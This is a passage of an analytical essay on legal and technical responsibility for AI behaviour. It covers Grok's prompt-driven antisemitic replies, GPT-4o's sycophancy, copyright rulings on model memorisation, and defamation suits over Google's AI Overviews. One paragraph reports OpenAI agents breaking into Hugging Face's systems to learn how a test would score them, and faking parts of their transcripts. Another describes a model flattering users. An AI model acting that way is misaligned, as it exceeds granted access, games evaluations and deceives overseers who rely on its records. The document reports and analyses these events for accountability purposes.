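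The same article describes a test in which *New York Times* reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's interface for programmers, using the system prompts from different dates. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say under the 16 May prompt and named the left under the 6 July prompt. By 11 July, its answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions. A version for businesses, without these instructions, was much more neutral. An outsider could run the same kind of test on the three lines that xAI blamed, but would lack the rest of the discarded instructions and the code that combined them with users' posts.

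Researchers also use published prompts. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect ideological bias in chatbots, takes the prompt of Grok 4, a newer model, as its neutral baseline. In that prompt, xAI tells the model to reject "inappropriate or vulgar" posts by Grok that turn up in search results. Willison records that xAI had discovered that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web and found the meme about MechaHitler. This time the word came from search results, so removing the three old lines would not have prevented it.

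### What the instructions do not explain

None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. If xAI's ablations were sound, these lines made hateful replies more likely, but the ablations do not explain why a request to be blunt and engaging led to praise of Hitler instead of, say, rude jokes about politicians.

xAI's answer was that the lines made Grok "ignore its core values" to please the user and repeat whatever leanings were already in the thread. That is a fair description of many of the replies, though it fits less well with those in which, according to Engadget, Grok brought up the Nazis unprompted. It is also an interpretation. Removing a sentence from a prompt can't reveal whether anything in the model corresponds to values that it set aside. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not "precisely understand" their system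 prompts and only predict the next word, having learned from a great deal of unfiltered text. Perhaps people who announce online that they tell it like it is often go on to say something bigoted, and the instruction made such continuations more probable. An attribution graph might test that guess, but only xAI could build one.

The explanation of the May incident has a similar but smaller gap. The instruction was about South African politics, which accounts for the topic of the replies. Without the instruction's wording, it is harder to say why it dominated answers about baseball.

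Musk gave another explanation in a post on 12 July, which Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". xAI had just called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". The two statements are compatible if xAI meant only that the faulty update was in other code. But if xAI meant that the model played no part, its ablations could not have established this, because they varied the instructions but not the weights. A model with different training might have produced merely chatty replies when given the same three lines.

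### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had a harder problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began releasing the update on 24 April. Late on 27 April it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. Willison found the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin", but compared the second to a good report on a server outage.

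That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the flattery to the rewards used late in training. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

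Restoring the old model is good evidence that the update was to blame, just as reversing the prompt was in May. Identifying which part of the update was responsible is much harder. Engineers can't remove the effect of a reward signal from finished weights, so a proper comparison requires retraining the model without that signal. Testing every combination of three changes could take eight training runs, and more to allow for chance.

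The changes may also have been harmless one at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward gives a frank answer 3 points more than a flattering one, and that two changes each add 2 points to the flattering answer. The frank answer still scores 1 point higher with either change alone, but the flattering answer scores 1 point higher with both. Someone who tested each change separately would find nothing wrong, and OpenAI says that each one had "looked beneficial individually". In this example, removing either change would have fixed the problem, so each is a but-for cause and neither is the whole explanation.

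OpenAI calls this an "early assessment" and says that each change "may have played a part". It gives no figures like those in its later goblin investigation. By OpenAI's account, the emergency prompt edit of 27 April removed much of the effect of a fault in training, so fixing Grok's behaviour by changing its prompt would not prove that the prompt caused it. The evidence that Grok's instructions caused the trouble in May is stronger because xAI reported that someone had added them just before it started.

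OpenAI's account is much more definite about fault. Some of its expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery. The company released the update anyway because the other tests looked good and a small group of users liked it. Those facts could help a claimant prove negligence more than a theory about reward signals could.

### Checking the company's account

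xAI had obvious reasons to prefer some explanations to others. In February 2025 users found that the prompt stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. A co-founder, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and had not asked anyone for confirmation. In May it was an unnamed employee again, and in July it was old code. None of these explanations involves a decision by the people in charge.

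Outsiders can confirm part of the account of the May incident. The identical replies and their sudden end fit an inserted instruction much better than an effect of training. But the replies would have looked the same whether or not a manager had approved the instruction, so an investigator would need access logs and staff messages to find out who was responsible.

OpenAI let outsiders see more in 2026, after its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers working for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, spent six days at OpenAI and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They examined some 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.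 They found that roughly 1,200 agents had been in contact and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how an automated test would score them. The researchers traced a sample of messages back to the transcripts and estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity. However, OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers could not question the main model involved, and they had agreed not to examine how training had produced its behavior. The records were also not wholly reliable, because agents had faked small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. A comment on the report on the forum LessWrong called for the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have.

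Nobody has published a comparable outside investigation of Grok's prompts, so it is unclear whether the rogue employee existed. Even if he did, the excuse is weak, because xAI knew after February that one person could rewrite a public chatbot's instructions without approval, and it happened again in May. The July explanation is weak for a similar reason. Somebody at xAI had written the old lines, and they closely resemble the one the company had just published on purpose.

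Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, suggested in the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to 'tell like it is.'* (2025) that the bigger question might be whether users had goaded Grok into its rants or flawed instructions had produced them. Musk had already said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". According to xAI's own findings, both were causes, because the instructions made Grok copy the tone of users who goaded it. The users' part in the posts is therefore a poor defence for xAI, which wrote the instructions.

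In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, US senators asked xAI what checks it had actually introduced after May and whether its tests before either update had shown any sign of trouble. The answers would be in xAI's internal records, which a court could order it to disclose.

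## GEMA v OpenAI and Getty v Stability AI

xAI and OpenAI could trace strange behaviour to an instruction or an update without saying what their models' weights contained. In a copyright case, the contents of the weights may decide who wins. If a model holds a copy of a song, its developer may be breaking the law by keeping the model on a server, even if no user ever asks for the song. In November 2025 courts in London and Munich ruled, a week apart, on whether a model contains the works its developer trained it on. The High Court in London found none in Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The Munich court, the Landgericht (LG) München I, found the lyrics of nine German songs in two of OpenAI's models.

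### Asking ChatGPT for nine songs

GEMA, a German collecting society, licenses music on behalf of songwriters and publishers. The songs in *GEMA v OpenAI* included "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach, "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer and three by the children's songwriter Rolf Zuckowski. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics. The parties disagreed about whether the lyrics were still in the models after training.

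GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the song lyrics. LG München I's judgment of 11 November 2025, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), records their prompts, which translate as "What are the lyrics of" or "What is the chorus of", followed by the title, and then "Please give me the first verse as well". The chatbot did not search the web during these tests, so it could not have fetched the words from a lyrics site.

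The answers mixed real lyrics with invented ones. For "36 Grad", ChatGPT gave the 25-word chorus exactly and then made up a first verse. For "Männer", it got the first four lines right, 15 words in all. It reproduced so much of five of the songs that the court had no doubt about them. For the other four, the exact passages were enough, because copyright can protect part of a work if that part is original.

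The court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. A rough calculation supports this even for the four lines of "Männer". Suppose a model that had never seen the song gave each of about 20 tokens a probability of 0.3, a high estimate for song lyrics. It would produce all 20 about once in 29 billion attempts.

OpenAI argued that the lawyers had provoked the answers, and gave an example of how a user can do that. It set ChatGPT a riddle of 13 small tasks, such as finding another word for "without breath", multiplying 6 by 6 and naming Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup, and told it to string the answers together. ChatGPT produced parts of the choruses of "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The court rightly thought that the riddle helped GEMA. The riddle contained the lyrics in disguise, whereas GEMA's questions contained little more than a title, so the words had to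 come from the model.

GEMA's lawyers tested GPT-4o through custom versions of the chatbot, which they had instructed to act as experts who know all song lyrics and can reproduce them correctly and completely. OpenAI could have emphasized this more. Such an instruction may make a model more likely to output a song's lyrics, but it doesn't contain them.

### No need to find the lyrics in the weights

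OpenAI also argued that GEMA had to identify a distinct piece of data in the model that corresponded to each song. This requirement would probably have ended the case, because even Anthropic's researchers can read little from the weights of their own models. But German law counts any physical fixation of a work as a copy if it can make the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or with a device. LG München I compared the models to an MP3 file, which discards some of the sound, and to a type of JPEG file that scatters the information about a picture. Both are copies, although neither keeps the work whole and in one place. The court held that it was enough that the weights as a whole enabled the model to produce recognisable lyrics.

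Some scholars had found a stricter requirement in decisions of the EU's Court of Justice, including one that refused copyright for the taste of a cream cheese. The court reasoned that tastes are subjective and variable, so nobody could identify the protected object precisely. The Munich judges replied that the cheese case was about whether something is a work at all. Nobody doubted that "Atemlos" is a work, and the cheese decision did not require a work's owner to say where in a machine a copy is stored.

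The judges then declined to decide how memorisation works. OpenAI had described its weights as reflecting relationships between tokens learned from the whole of the training data. The court said it made no difference whether one called this storing, copying or reflecting, because the lyrics had been in the training data and a simple question reproduced them. It therefore traced the lyrics from the training data to the answer without explaining the computation in between. It also did not try to identify which web page the model had learned them from, a question that text matching or influence functions can help investigate.

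OpenAI's best defence was an exception in EU law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. The court accepted that the exception applies to AI training in principle and covers copies a developer makes while assembling the training data. But a lyric that stays in the finished model serves no further analysis, so the exception does not cover it. The judges concluded that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, they cannot rely on the exception to train models on copyright works.

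### Why OpenAI and not the user

OpenAI argued that the provider of a general-purpose model should not be responsible for its answers. LG München I looked at who had control. OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models, designed them and run them, while the user had typed a short question that specified none of the words. The judges contrasted this with an online service that records radio programmes on request. Such a service does not shape what it records, and German courts treat its user as the person who makes the copy. The judges left open the possibility that a user who provokes an output, as OpenAI did with its riddle, is responsible for it instead.

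Like the manufacturer of Matthias's lift, OpenAI could not have predicted exactly what its models would learn, including which songs they would memorise. But the court, much as Kroll recommends, looked to OpenAI's earlier decisions about what to train on and what to offer the public, and found that these gave it sufficient control.

Damages also required fault, and the court found that OpenAI had been at least negligent. In 2021 researchers, one of whom worked for OpenAI when the study came out, had extracted more than 600 passages of training data word for word from one of its earlier models. So the company knew that its models memorised text, which was enough for negligence even if it did not know which texts. The court rejected the excuse that the law was unsettled, noting that OpenAI had not claimed to have taken legal advice.

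The court ordered OpenAI to stop copying the lyrics, both in the models and in their answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. OpenAI must also disclose its revenue from the infringements and pay damages, which the court has yet to calculate. The part of the order about the models is harder to obey, because a filter can stop a chatbot from printing a lyric but doesn't change the weights. OpenAI asked for high security against the profits it would lose if it had to shut the models down for about 18 months until the appeal. The judges replied that OpenAI itself had said it could train a new model in six months. An appeal is pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court.

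GEMA lost on one point, its claim that ChatGPT had violated some of the songwriters' personality rights by crediting them with lyrics it had partly invented. The court rejected the claim because the altered texts were still versions of the writers' own songs, and because the mistake concerned only their professional lives and did no serious harm there.

### How researchers measure memorisation

Comparing answers with originals works well when a model recites a song on request. It says less about passages that appear only occasionally. For these, researchers look at the probabilities that the model gives to each token. If $c$ is the text that comes before a passage and $x_1,\dots,x_k$ are its tokens, the probability of the whole passage is the product

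$$P(x_1,\dots,x_k \mid c)=\prod_{i=1}^{k} p(x_i \mid c,\,x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Because the probabilities multiply, small differences in each token's probability greatly change the probability of the whole passage. The table shows this for a passage of 50 tokens, roughly 35 to 40 English words.

| Probability of each token | Probability of the whole passage | Attempts for an even chance of seeing it |
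|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | 135 |
| 0.50 | about $10^{-15}$ | about 780 trillion |

A model that gets each token of a 50-token passage right half the time has learned a good deal about the text's style, but in practice it will never reproduce the whole passage. To reproduce it in half of its attempts, the model must give the right tokens a typical probability of about 0.986. Ordinary knowledge of a language rarely produces probabilities that high for 50 tokens in a row, so a high probability of reproducing the passage is good evidence of memorisation.

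A model's near certainty isn't conclusive, however, because a model will also continue the alphabet or a standard legal disclaimer with near certainty, and it may have learned these from thousands of documents. The Munich judgment mentions that researchers can detect memorisation from a model's certainty alone, without knowing what was in the training data. This inference is safest if they also measure the model's certainty about similar texts that it cannot have seen, such as songs released after its training.

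The result also depends on how the software picks tokens. Suppose a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.6. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so it reproduces the passage every time. With random picks, it would do so about eight times in a trillion. Now suppose each token has a probability close to 1 except one, which has 0.45 while a wrong token has 0.5. At temperature zero, the software always picks the wrong token there, but random picks will produce the passage fairly often. GEMA argued that this randomness is not part of the model, because OpenAI adds it afterwards and could switch it off.

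Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured these probabilities for whole books. They gave models 50 tokens from a book, calculated the probability of the next 50, then moved a little further on and did the same again. Since the weights were public, they could calculate the probabilities directly instead of generating each passage many times. Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce passages at least half the time. The researchers later got the model to generate nearly the whole book from its opening line.

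Whether a language model contains the books in its training data depends on the model and the book, which makes it difficult for lawyers to sue on behalf of thousands of authors at once. The test also requires more of the user than GEMA's. Few people will type 50 tokens of a novel into a chatbot to get the next 50, so a high score shows that the text is in the weights, but not that ordinary users are likely to see it.

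### Accident or copy

The main objection to the Munich ruling is that it mistakes a side effect of learning for copying. OpenAI told the court that it had not designed its models to reproduce training data, and that such reproduction was a "rare bug" it was working to fix. On this view, a developer makes a copy when it downloads a lyric, and a chatbot may make another when it prints the lyric, but the model itself contains only statistics about language. By the same reasoning, someone who knows "Atemlos" by heart has not copied it until she writes it down. German legal scholars were already divided over the issue before the ruling.

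An accidental copy is still a copy, and a developer's intentions matter mainly in deciding whether it was at fault. The judges thought it unfair to extend the data-mining exception to memorised works, because memorisation results entirely from what developers do, and under the exception songwriters would bear all the risk without being paid.

Counting the information seems to weaken the claim that the weights contain only statistics. As in Suzuki and Wang's proof, an efficient code needs about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for a token with probability $p$. If a model that has never seen a lyric gives each token a probability of 0.25, and a model that has memorised it gives each one 0.99, then fifty tokens take 100 bits with the first model and less than one bit with the second. A user who types in the title supplies very little of this difference of about 99 bits, so nearly all of it must be in the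 weights. Statistics that determine a text word for word are hard to distinguish from an encoded copy of it.

The comparison with human memory is better, and perhaps it shows that the law has never had to apply its definition of a copy consistently. But nobody can install a singer's memory on thousands of servers and sell access to it, which is the kind of exploitation that copyright exists to control.

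The ruling is most open to criticism on where memorisation begins. A model gives some probability to every possible text, including songs that nobody has written yet, so the ability to produce a text cannot be the test. The court added that a copy may exist even if extracting it takes special knowledge or full access to the weights. The nine songs in the case were far from borderline, since very simple questions produced them. If a passage appeared only once in 200 attempts, a court would have to decide whether that was often enough to count as memorisation. It would help to ask how probable the passage would be in a model that had never seen it.

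### Getty's photographs and watermarks

Getty Images licenses photographs and videos to newspapers, advertisers and other businesses. It sued Stability AI, the English company that released Stable Diffusion, for scraping millions of pictures from its websites to train the model. By the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty had dropped most of its copyright claim. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) explains that Getty dropped its complaint about training because it had no evidence that anyone had trained the model in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its complaint about pictures that resembled its own, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them.

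A claim of secondary infringement remained. British law forbids a business to import or distribute an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An article from abroad counts as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this definition because making its weights had involved copying photographs. Getty did not argue that the model itself was a copy of any photograph or that it stored any copies.

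The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an article can be intangible, as a model is, but held that it must be a copy of a work to count as an infringing copy. She wrote that the weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, both sides agreed that the weights stored no visual information from the training pictures. So, unlike the Munich judges, she did not have to choose between rival accounts of what was in the model.

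Getty did better with its trade mark claims. It puts a watermark with its name, or that of its subsidiary iStock, on every picture on its websites, and customers pay for a version without it. Stable Diffusion had learned to add such watermarks to pictures it generated. Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* (2025) reports that Smith found infringement in a handful of images, most of them with iStock's mark and only one with Getty's. The law firm CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that the finding covers only versions 1.x and 2.x of the model, which Stability has since retired.

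A trade mark claim is about the sign that a customer sees, so Getty did not have to prove anything about the weights. A model with no copies in it can therefore still break the law by reproducing a watermark. The watermarks also fit researchers' suspicion that repetition in the training data causes memorisation, since the same watermark appears on a great many photographs, while a single photograph may appear only once.

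### Why the courts reached different answers

The technology explains less of the difference between the two cases than one might expect. Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matches the prompt, which is very unlike predicting the next word of a song. But diffusion models can memorise too. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) recovered about a hundred near-copies of training pictures from an early version of Stable Diffusion. The attack targeted 350,000 pictures that appeared many times in the training data, so memorisation was rare even where it was most likely. Still, it might have mattered to a claimant who owned one of the copied pictures.

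The evidence in the two cases differed far more. GEMA showed the court nine lyrics, each next to a set of answers from OpenAI's model. Getty had examples of generated pictures that it considered too close to its own, but withdrew that part of its claim before the judge ruled on it. The law firm Paul, Weiss considers the judge's finding in Getty specific to Stability's model, and points out that the parties did not fully argue whether models can memorise pictures by fitting their training data too closely.

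The way Getty argued its case left the judge little choice, but Getty may have had good reason to argue it that way. It claimed that a model is an infringing copy because of how its developer made it. If that had been right, the claim would have covered every photograph in the training data. A claim based on memorisation would have covered only the photographs that the model could reproduce, which might have been very few. GEMA needed to show memorisation of only nine songs, famous ones whose lyrics many websites are likely to have copied out in full.

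The statutes mattered mainly because they shaped these choices. British law also counts storing a work electronically as copying, so proof like GEMA's might well have succeeded in London. But the training took place abroad, which forced Getty to rely on the rules about imported articles. GEMA avoided this problem because OpenAI kept its models on servers in several European countries, including Germany, and each memorised lyric was a new copy there.

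Smith's judgment is therefore weak authority for the view that AI models never contain copies of their training data. The Munich ruling is stronger authority that they sometimes do, though only for texts that a model can be shown to reproduce.

### Suno, Gemini and the Getty appeal

The same Munich court went further on 31 July 2026 in *GEMA v Suno* (LG München I, 2026). Suno is an American company whose software turns lyrics and a choice of style into finished recordings. The software combines a transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, with a diffusion model, the type Stability AI used. Suno had trained it on millions of complete recordings, including the six songs at issue, which it had copied from YouTube by getting around a barrier against downloading.

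GEMA's test was harder to interpret this time. Its staff and lawyers typed in each song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", but no melody, harmony or rhythm. The lyrics in the recordings therefore proved nothing, so GEMA had to rely on the music. The testers also repeated their prompts and chose the most striking result for each song. They entered the same prompt 4 times for "Mambo No. 5", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and 176 times for "Atemlos".

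Suno makes two recordings for each prompt, so the "Atemlos" prompt should have produced 352. If a single recording has only a 1 per cent chance of matching the original, the chance of at least one match in 352 is

$$1-0.99^{352}\approx 0.97$$

In the eight recordings for "Mambo No. 5", it would be only about 0.08. A long melody would hardly turn up by luck even in 352 recordings, so coincidence is still not a plausible explanation. But with so many attempts, it is unclear how often an ordinary user would hear the song. GEMA answered that the other recordings also infringed its members' rights, and that users often paste in the lyrics of existing songs.

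The court found Suno liable for copying the songs for training in the United States, memorising them in a model on German servers, offering that model to the public, and reproducing the songs in its output. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a branch of Britain's journalists' union, reports that the judges spent 30 pages on the American doctrine of fair use to decide the claim about training. A German law on collecting societies gave them jurisdiction over what Suno did in America. The Freelance also says that the ruling on memorisation directly contradicts the one in Getty's case. That overstates the conflict, since Getty never asked the London court to find that Stable Diffusion had memorised anything.

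The EU's Court of Justice may soon settle part of the law for all member states. GEMA asked the Munich judges in the OpenAI case to refer questions to it, but they thought the law was clear enough. A Hungarian court had already referred some in April 2025 in *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian news publisher complains that Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, reproduced its journalism. In November 2026 an Advocate General, whose advice does not bind the court, suggested that Google could be liable for answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. This is in line with the Munich rulings on outputs. It need not affect the dispute about weights, because a chatbot can also copy a news article it has just retrieved from the web.

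In a short ruling in December 2025, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith, at the High Court of Justice in London, gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which no court had previously considered for an AI model. She refused Stability permission to appeal over the trade marks. She also insisted that her order record that Getty had pursued its other copyright claims to the end of the trial and then abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest that a court had decided them. Those claims were not part of the appeal, which the Court of Appeal heard in November 2026, so the appeal will leave some UK questions about AI and copyright unanswered (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

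If Getty's reading of the statute prevails, a claimant in Britain will only have to show that making the weights involved copying the work in a way that would have been unlawful in the UK, and that the business distributing the model knew or had reason to believe this. The evidence for that would be in the developer's training records. The claimant will not have to show that the model has memorised anything. If Getty loses, owners of photographs will probably have to get the model to reproduce their work, as GEMA did, and most of them may be unable to.

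## Two lawsuits over false statements by Google's AI

GEMA won by showing that ChatGPT's answers matched existing songs. Someone falsely accused of fraud by an AI often has no such match to show, because the accusation may not come from anything a person wrote. In 2026, judges in Munich and the US state of Delaware dealt with accusations invented by Google's AI. The Munich court ordered Google to stop spreading them without asking what anyone at the company had known. The Delaware case may depend on what people at Google knew, even though none of them wrote the accusations.

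### An answer that began with "Yes"

Google's AI Overviews appear above the ordinary search results. The software finds web pages relevant to the search, and a language model summarises them and adds links. On 20 January 2026 someone searched for the online shop of a Munich publishing house together with "Betrugsmasche", German for a scam. LG München I (2026) noted in its judgment of 28 May that Google's autocomplete suggested that word after the shop's name.

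The overview began with "Yes" and said the shop was known for dubious business practices. It accused the shop of luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, demanding money from people who had already paid, and changing its name and web address to avoid identification. It linked the shop to other companies, listed the signs of the "alleged scam" and advised readers what to do. A search six days later produced a different text, which repeated some of the accusations and added one about bills based on phone calls that had never taken place.

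The publishing house and a related publisher applied for an injunction. They submitted copies of the overviews to prove what Google had displayed. A sworn statement said that they had no connection with the other companies.

Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about a different business and did not mention the publishers. The software had probably confused the publishers with that business. A later overview for the same search included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company, which also suggests a mix-up. The judges did not investigate whether the search had ranked the wrong article too highly or the model had merged the two businesses while writing.

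### Why the missing source helped the publishers

A German court can order anyone who unlawfully interferes with another's rights to stop, whether or not they were at fault. Those rights include a company's reputation. (Data protection law, which individuals have used against chatbots that invent things about them, was no help here because it protects only human beings.)

The law is stricter with someone who makes a false statement than with someone who helps others spread it. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice put search engines in the second group. They cannot check the whole web, so they need to act only after a specific warning about an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule should cover its overviews, because they automatically displayed information from other people's websites, which Google did not adopt as its own.

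LG München I disagreed because the overview evaluated the search results in new words and under new headings, and even the opening "Yes" went beyond a list of links. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Above all, none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies, so Google could hardly say that it was passing on someone else's accusation.

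The missing source was therefore the publishers' best evidence. If the law firm's article had accused them, Google could have argued that it was only passing on the accusation, and the publishers could have sued the law firm. The judges pointed out that the publishers had no claim against the people who wrote the linked pages, because those pages did not mention them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the victim of a less obvious falsehood would have had no one to sue.

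It was also far easier to establish that the source was missing than to trace an answer to a model's training data, because the judges had to compare the overview with a handful of pages, not billions. The publishers did not have to rule out that the accusation appeared elsewhere, on a page that the overview did not link to or in a text that the model had learned from.

Some of the accusations, such as ignoring customers' letters, may have come from complaints on review sites. The judges held Google responsible for these as well as for the claims without a source, because it had formulated them itself. They also required Google to show that the accusations were true, as German law does with factual claims that damage someone's reputation, and did not accept reviews by unknown customers as proof. It is less clear what would happen if an overview accurately reported that several customers on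 a named site had complained about unanswered letters.

This burden of proof worked like a rebuttable presumption that the accusations were false. The presumption did not cover the overview's claim that the publishers worked with a certain debt collection company, because working with debt collectors is not disreputable. The publishers therefore had to show that this claim was false. Their sworn statement did not mention it, so the court refused to forbid the claim.

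### Who should have checked the overview

Google's lawyers told the court that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a false statement does not become lawful just because a reader could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers, whose front pages must be accurate even for people who read only the headlines. The overview was complete in itself and contained no sign that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if users had to check every link. This is their best answer, because a company that offers a summary to save people from reading the sources can't reasonably expect them to read those sources.

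The judges said Google could have checked the overview itself, at least by comparing it with the pages it was based on. This comparison doesn't require understanding the model's weights. A text search would have caught this error, because the publishers' names did not appear in the law firm's article. Subtler errors would be harder to catch, since a page can mention the right company without supporting the summary's claim about it, and a second model used to check the first could also make mistakes.

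The judges left open whether Google's duty to check begins only when someone complains, because the publishers had already complained by email on 2 February. Google answered the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled in the form, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had produced much the same accusations. Google argued that the complaints had not revealed an obvious violation. The judges thought that limiting the duty to obvious violations made no sense for an overview, because Google could compare the text with its sources without contacting anyone.

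By the April hearing, the accusations had disappeared from the overviews, and Google argued that there was no longer any danger of repetition. But Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if the accusations returned. The model's unpredictability also counted against the company, because it could not rule out that its algorithms would produce them again.

Free speech did not protect the overview either. The judges classed some of the accusations as opinions, which German law protects even if they are harsh or unreasonable. But these opinions rested on a false connection with other companies. The judges also gave them less weight than a human critic's views because an algorithm had produced them and they expressed no one's conviction. Readers may have an interest in warnings about dishonest businesses, whoever or whatever writes them, but that interest carries less weight here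 because the warning was false.

### An interim order and a different view in Berlin

The order is not limited to searches in Germany, and Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. But the order is interim. The judges decided on documents and sworn statements, without a full trial, and awarded no damages. Damages would normally require fault, so a claim for them would raise questions about Google's conduct that the judges did not have to decide.

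A Google spokesperson said that the company invests heavily in the quality of its overviews so that "the vast majority of answers provide accurate information" (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). Google announced in June that it would appeal, and no decision appears to have come out by early December.

Four days after the Munich judgment, another German court took a different view of who controls such texts. A perfume distributor asked the court to stop a Dublin-based search company from naming the distributor's brands in AI summaries that listed cheap imitations. LG Berlin II (2026) refused, holding that the company did not steer the content of the summaries and only provided the technology for presenting what other websites said.

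The two results are compatible. Trade mark infringement in European law depends on whether a company uses a brand in its own commercial communication, which is a narrower question than whether it has made a false statement. The Berlin summaries were also supported by the linked websites, which did compare the imitations with the brands. The two courts' views on control are harder to reconcile. The Munich judges relied on Google's influence over its algorithms, while the Berlin judges looked for control over how the particular text used the brand. A search company has a great deal of control over its algorithms but not much over how a particular text uses a brand. For a false accusation, control over the algorithms seems the fairer test, because otherwise a company could escape responsibility by building a system whose output it cannot foresee.

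Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) points out that no AI system can be right all the time, and that Google might respond to a defeat on appeal by switching off its overviews in Germany. A chatbot company could not do that so easily, because generated answers are its whole product. This is a serious drawback of liability without fault. It would be much smaller if the higher court required Google to act only after a complaint, a limit that the Munich judges left open.

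### What Starbuck has to prove

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. In October 2025 he sued Google in Delaware for 15 million dollars, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. His complaint lists 22 answers that Google's AI gave between 14 August and 17 October. They include claims that he had raped a minor, stalked a fictitious ex-wife and shot a man in the leg. In Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams noted that Google did not contend that any of them was true. Starbuck also says the AI invented sources for its accusations.

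In the United States, defamation generally requires fault. A private person usually has to prove at least negligence. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or showed reckless disregard for whether it was. It doesn't require spite. The Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that recklessness requires the publisher to have actually had serious doubts about the truth. A public figure must prove actual malice by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases.

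The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which an Alabama official sued the newspaper over an advertisement that contained errors. The Supreme Court feared that people would stop criticising officials if an honest mistake could cost them a fortune. Articles in the newspaper's own files would have exposed some of the errors, but the Court held that this was not enough, because the people responsible for publishing the advertisement had to have that knowledge themselves.

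On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's case. At this early stage, a Delaware court accepts the claimant's factual allegations as true and asks only whether the claimant could possibly succeed. For the purposes of its motion, Google accepted that an AI's output can be defamatory, and both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure. Unlike in Munich, Google did not argue that it was merely passing on other people's content.

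### Whose mind counts

A reporter and an editor are usually responsible for a sentence in a newspaper, but nobody had either role when Google's AI wrote that Starbuck had shot a man. The model is not a person in law, so Starbuck has to find a human whose knowledge counts. Tenzer's *Defamation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that such claims remain viable because people and companies create and curate AI systems. But that does not identify whose knowledge counts at a company as large as Google.

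Several groups at Google could be the ones whose knowledge matters, and each knows something different. The engineers know that the model makes mistakes but may know nothing about Starbuck, while the lawyers know about his complaints but perhaps not how to correct the model. American law does not allow Starbuck to combine what they know to show that the company acted with malice. As Adams explained, he must ultimately prove that particular individuals responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. This is another instance of the problem of many hands. Malice could be harder to prove against a company that keeps its lawyers and engineers apart than against a small firm where one person does both jobs.

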